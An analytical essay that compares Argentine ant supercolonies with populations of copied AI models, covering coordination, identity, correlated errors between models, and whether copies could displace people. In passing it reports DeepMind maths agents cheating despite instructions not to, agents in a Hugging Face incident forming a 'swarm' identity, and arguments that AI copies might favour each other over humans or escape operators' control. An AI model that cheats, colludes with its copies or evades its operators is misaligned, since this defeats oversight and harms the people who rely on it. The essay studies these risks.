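The economist Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. Brains and small teams share values more fully than species and nations do, and he takes this as a sign that values are hard to keep alike on a large scale. He also expects copies that specialise in different tasks to diverge, perhaps so far that nobody could merge what they had learned into one mind. Restarting every worker from the same saved version would prevent this, but that version might do each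 job much worse than a specialist. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the benefits Shulman described.

The evidence from ants supports each writer on a different point. Members of a supercolony have continued to accept each other across continents for about a century, so something that unites a small group can also unite an enormous one. But researchers have traced shared food over only tens of metres, which fits Hanson's view that coordination needs more than a common identity.

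Other writers have drawn briefer comparisons with ants or invasive species. *Superorganism* (Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, 2012), a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the term "superorganism" to both ants and groups of copied minds. *A Phylogeny of Agents*, a forum post, compares a fully automated firm to an ant colony to show that observers can describe one group in several ways, such as a market or a single mind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs could become like an invasive species and out-compete humans.

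*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another over humans, because AIs have far more in common with each other than with people. (The paper states the inequality in Hamilton's rule backwards.) Argentine ants are a counterexample to the broader idea that similarity leads to favouritism. Ants from rival supercolonies are much more like each other than like native ants, yet they kill each other.

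Exact copies have a relatedness of 1 when they compete with other models, so selection could favour copies that help each other whenever this benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. But this works only if helping leads to more copies of the same model. Companies decide which models to run, and they have little reason to run more copies of a model that puts its effort into helping other copies instead of doing customers' tasks.

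### Likenesses and differences

| | Ants of one supercolony | Copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What members share | A colony odour, though their genes vary | Identical weights, at least at the start |
| What sets their goals | Evolved behaviour | Training, and each copy's instructions |
| Range of communication | Tens of metres | Any distance, if they have a connection |
| How variation enters | Mutation and mating, over generations | Fine-tuning (further training), new versions and diverging memories |
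| How an outsider could fake membership | By carrying the colony's odour | By writing as if it were a copy, or by using a copy's login details |
| What limits their numbers | Food, water, nest sites and rivals | Computers, electricity and money |
| Who can stop them | People, but only locally | The operator, if it notices in time and still has control |

### Where the ants understate the case

Copying an AI model is exact and fast. An ant colony needs weeks to raise a worker, which then has to learn the colony's odour. An operator with spare computers can start another copy almost at once, with everything the model learned in training. If one copy gains a new skill through fine-tuning, the operator can apply the same change to every copy of that version. Separate changes made for different jobs may be harder to combine, as Hanson pointed out.

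Copies can also send messages anywhere. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that in a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems and had a public bulletin board for sharing research findings. He adds that agents without such a channel tend to improvise one.

But copies that can communicate over long distances still have to read each other's messages. If each of 1,000 copies posts one message an hour and reads all the others, the group has to read almost a million messages an hour. Ten times as many copies would have to read a hundred times as many. Ants avoid this problem because each one responds only to what is close by. A very large group of copies would probably also have to divide into smaller teams, though these could form around tasks instead of places.

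### Where the ants overstate the case

People can instruct AI copies to work against each other, whereas no one can order an ant to work against its own colony. For example, two companies could use the same model to negotiate with each other, with one copy trying to raise the price and the other trying to lower it.

*The Pando Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions how real such a contest would be. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system. The post compares AI models to it because, in both cases, it is unclear what counts as one individual. It asks readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and make their hands fight. This is hard to do in earnest because each side has too much information about the other. Copies of a model may be poor opponents for the same reason.

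The toothpick example probably exaggerates the difficulty, because one brain controls both hands, while two copies with separate inputs cannot read each other's plans. In the pricing experiments, short-sighted copies did compete with each other. The concern is more serious when an operator wants one copy to catch another's mistakes, because both may make the same ones.

Training can also give copies a shared tendency that their instructions do not remove. The DeepMind agents were told in their prompt not to cheat and warned that they would get zero credit if they did, yet Clark calls them "cheating math agents" in his headline. Copies with opposing instructions can therefore be divided on one matter and still behave alike on others.

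AI copies also diverge much faster than ants do. The ants of the main European supercolony have mostly accepted each other for about a century, partly because workers would kill a queen with a foreign odour. AI copies are not known to remove copies that differ. Their memories start to differ with the first message they receive, and an operator who wants them alike again has to restart them from the saved weights.

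Idowu and colleagues point out that people can duplicate, modify or restart agents at almost no cost. If a platform banned a model, its developer could change the weights by 1% and present the result as a new one. There is no accepted rule for when a changed model stops being the same model. With Argentine ants, researchers can usually tell whether two ants belong to the same supercolony by testing whether they fight.

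It isn't clear which group a copy would treat as its own. According to the forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a model may identify with its weights, one running copy, a persona or a whole family of models, and a conversation can change which one it identifies with. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, argues that a model's idea of itself affects what it does.

The post notes that some agents in the Hugging Face incident called their group a "swarm", and suggests that this identity spread through their messages. A commenter thinks the agents may just have helped others in the hope of getting help back. If so, an agent should stop helping when it expects nothing in return, whereas a group identity might survive that but change with the conversation.

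An unstable identity would also be easy to exploit. A parasite has to carry the right chemicals to enter an ant colony, but an impostor among AI agents may only need to write a convincing message, because the other agents cannot see its weights. The operator, however, can check which model is running on its own machines.

Operators can also intervene in ways that have no parallel within a supercolony. They can cut off an agent's messages, take away its tools, confine it to low-risk work or remove it. They can also stop serving a whole model everywhere at once, whereas poison kills ants only near where people put it. But operators may discover a problem late, and they cannot recall weights that someone has copied to another organisation's computers.

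### Rival models and rival supercolonies

Models from different developers may resemble rival supercolonies, each internally uniform and competing with the others. The developers compete for customers and hardware, and each could train its models to distrust other developers' agents. If the resemblance holds, it would be hard for a single model to dominate, since even the Large Supercolony has lost many sites to the Lake Hodges supercolony.

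But competition between Argentine ant supercolonies does not protect native ants. Ants from any of the supercolonies displace other species, and when one supercolony takes a site from another, Argentine ants still occupy it. Similarly, rivalry between AI developers might prevent any one model from taking over but still fail to preserve people's influence.

The hostility between rival supercolonies may not carry over to AI. Ants from rival supercolonies fight because they smell different, while models from different developers can read each other's messages and may have compatible tasks. The models may also be similar despite their different brand names. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When a Google model and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer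 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

### Uniform populations can fail together

An input that misleads one AI copy will probably mislead the rest, just as a disease that harms one ant in a genetically uniform supercolony will probably harm the others. Using several different models should reduce this danger, but perhaps by less than one would expect.

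Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Source of questions | Models | Questions | Average agreement | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points in the Helm data and 7 in the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If that trend continues, better models will be less useful as independent checks on one another.

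Random choice is a low baseline, however. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who took the test separately would also agree more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise agreement, because accurate models would choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Neither problem easily explains why models from the same company agree more than other models of similar accuracy.

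The researchers also simulated firms that each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none, however many firms there were. Some of this agreement may be justified, since several models can correctly judge that an applicant is unsuitable.

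Shared errors also make checking harder, because a model grading another's answers will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. In some cases, judges overrated models from their own company by an especially large amount.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for shared forecasting errors by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares such uniformity to planting one crop variety in every field, which works well until a disease arrives that the variety cannot resist.

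Correlation matters because averaging removes only the errors that forecasters do not share. If n equally accurate forecasters have no common bias and the errors of every pair have correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent forecasters. This gives:

| Correlation of errors | Three forecasters are worth | A thousand are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
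| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.77, adding hundreds more forecasters makes almost no difference. Copies with the same input and no randomness in their output are in the bottom row, where the number of copies doesn't matter.

But the 0.77 is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose that half the questions resolve as "yes", and that two forecasters guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86.

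All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts could not remove the shared bias. These models are several generations old, and the size of the bias may be different in current ones.

Correlated failure complicates the argument that AI copies could gain a decisive advantage. A large group of copies may all pursue the same mistaken plan, as many agents did in the Hugging Face incident, and people could use a single weakness against all of them. But the same uniformity can harm people in many places at once if they rely on the copies. Developers can also repair a weakness in every copy with one update, which no ant colony can do.

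### From native ants to people

Unlike native ants, people can study their opponents and change the rules of the contest by passing laws, restricting access to hardware and disconnecting machines. They can also exploit the lack of fighting within an opponent's population, as land managers in Texas did when they gave tawny crazy ants a pathogen.

Planning does not guarantee success, as people's efforts against Argentine ants show. After decades of pesticide use, the ants still live in most of the places in coastal southern California that researchers have rechecked. But the ants are mainly a nuisance to people, so this is weak evidence of how hard people would try against a threat to themselves. AI copies are also easier to locate than ants, because large models run on expensive equipment that someone owns.

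The comparison with ants also leaves out the ability of capable AI agents to plan, conceal what they are doing and adapt to countermeasures. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the chance to move first as people's only advantage, and warns that competition between developers is using it up. That seems too pessimistic while people control the computers and the electricity, but they could lose some of this control if they let AI systems manage both.

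A group can displace others without a common plan, as Argentine ants do. *The Pando Problem* gives the human example of European colonisers, who transformed continents although many explorers, traders and settlers acted without coordination. AI copies with similar habits might have a large combined effect even if each did only its own task. In one respect the colonisers are a closer comparison than the ants, because they and the people they colonised could plan, negotiate and form alliances.

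Such stories can also mislead by making hostility seem inevitable when we apply words such as "war" and "invasion" to AI copies as well as ants. These words suggest intentions that ants don't have. Aeon's *The strange and turbulent global world of ant geopolitics* describes a growing wish to resist human analogies for ants, whose societies look less familiar the longer people study them.

Native ants also had no choice about the arrival of Argentine ants, while people run AI copies because they find them useful. Copies could replace people in jobs and decisions through a long series of such choices, without any fighting. Experiments that place two ant species at the same bait can't measure how likely that is.
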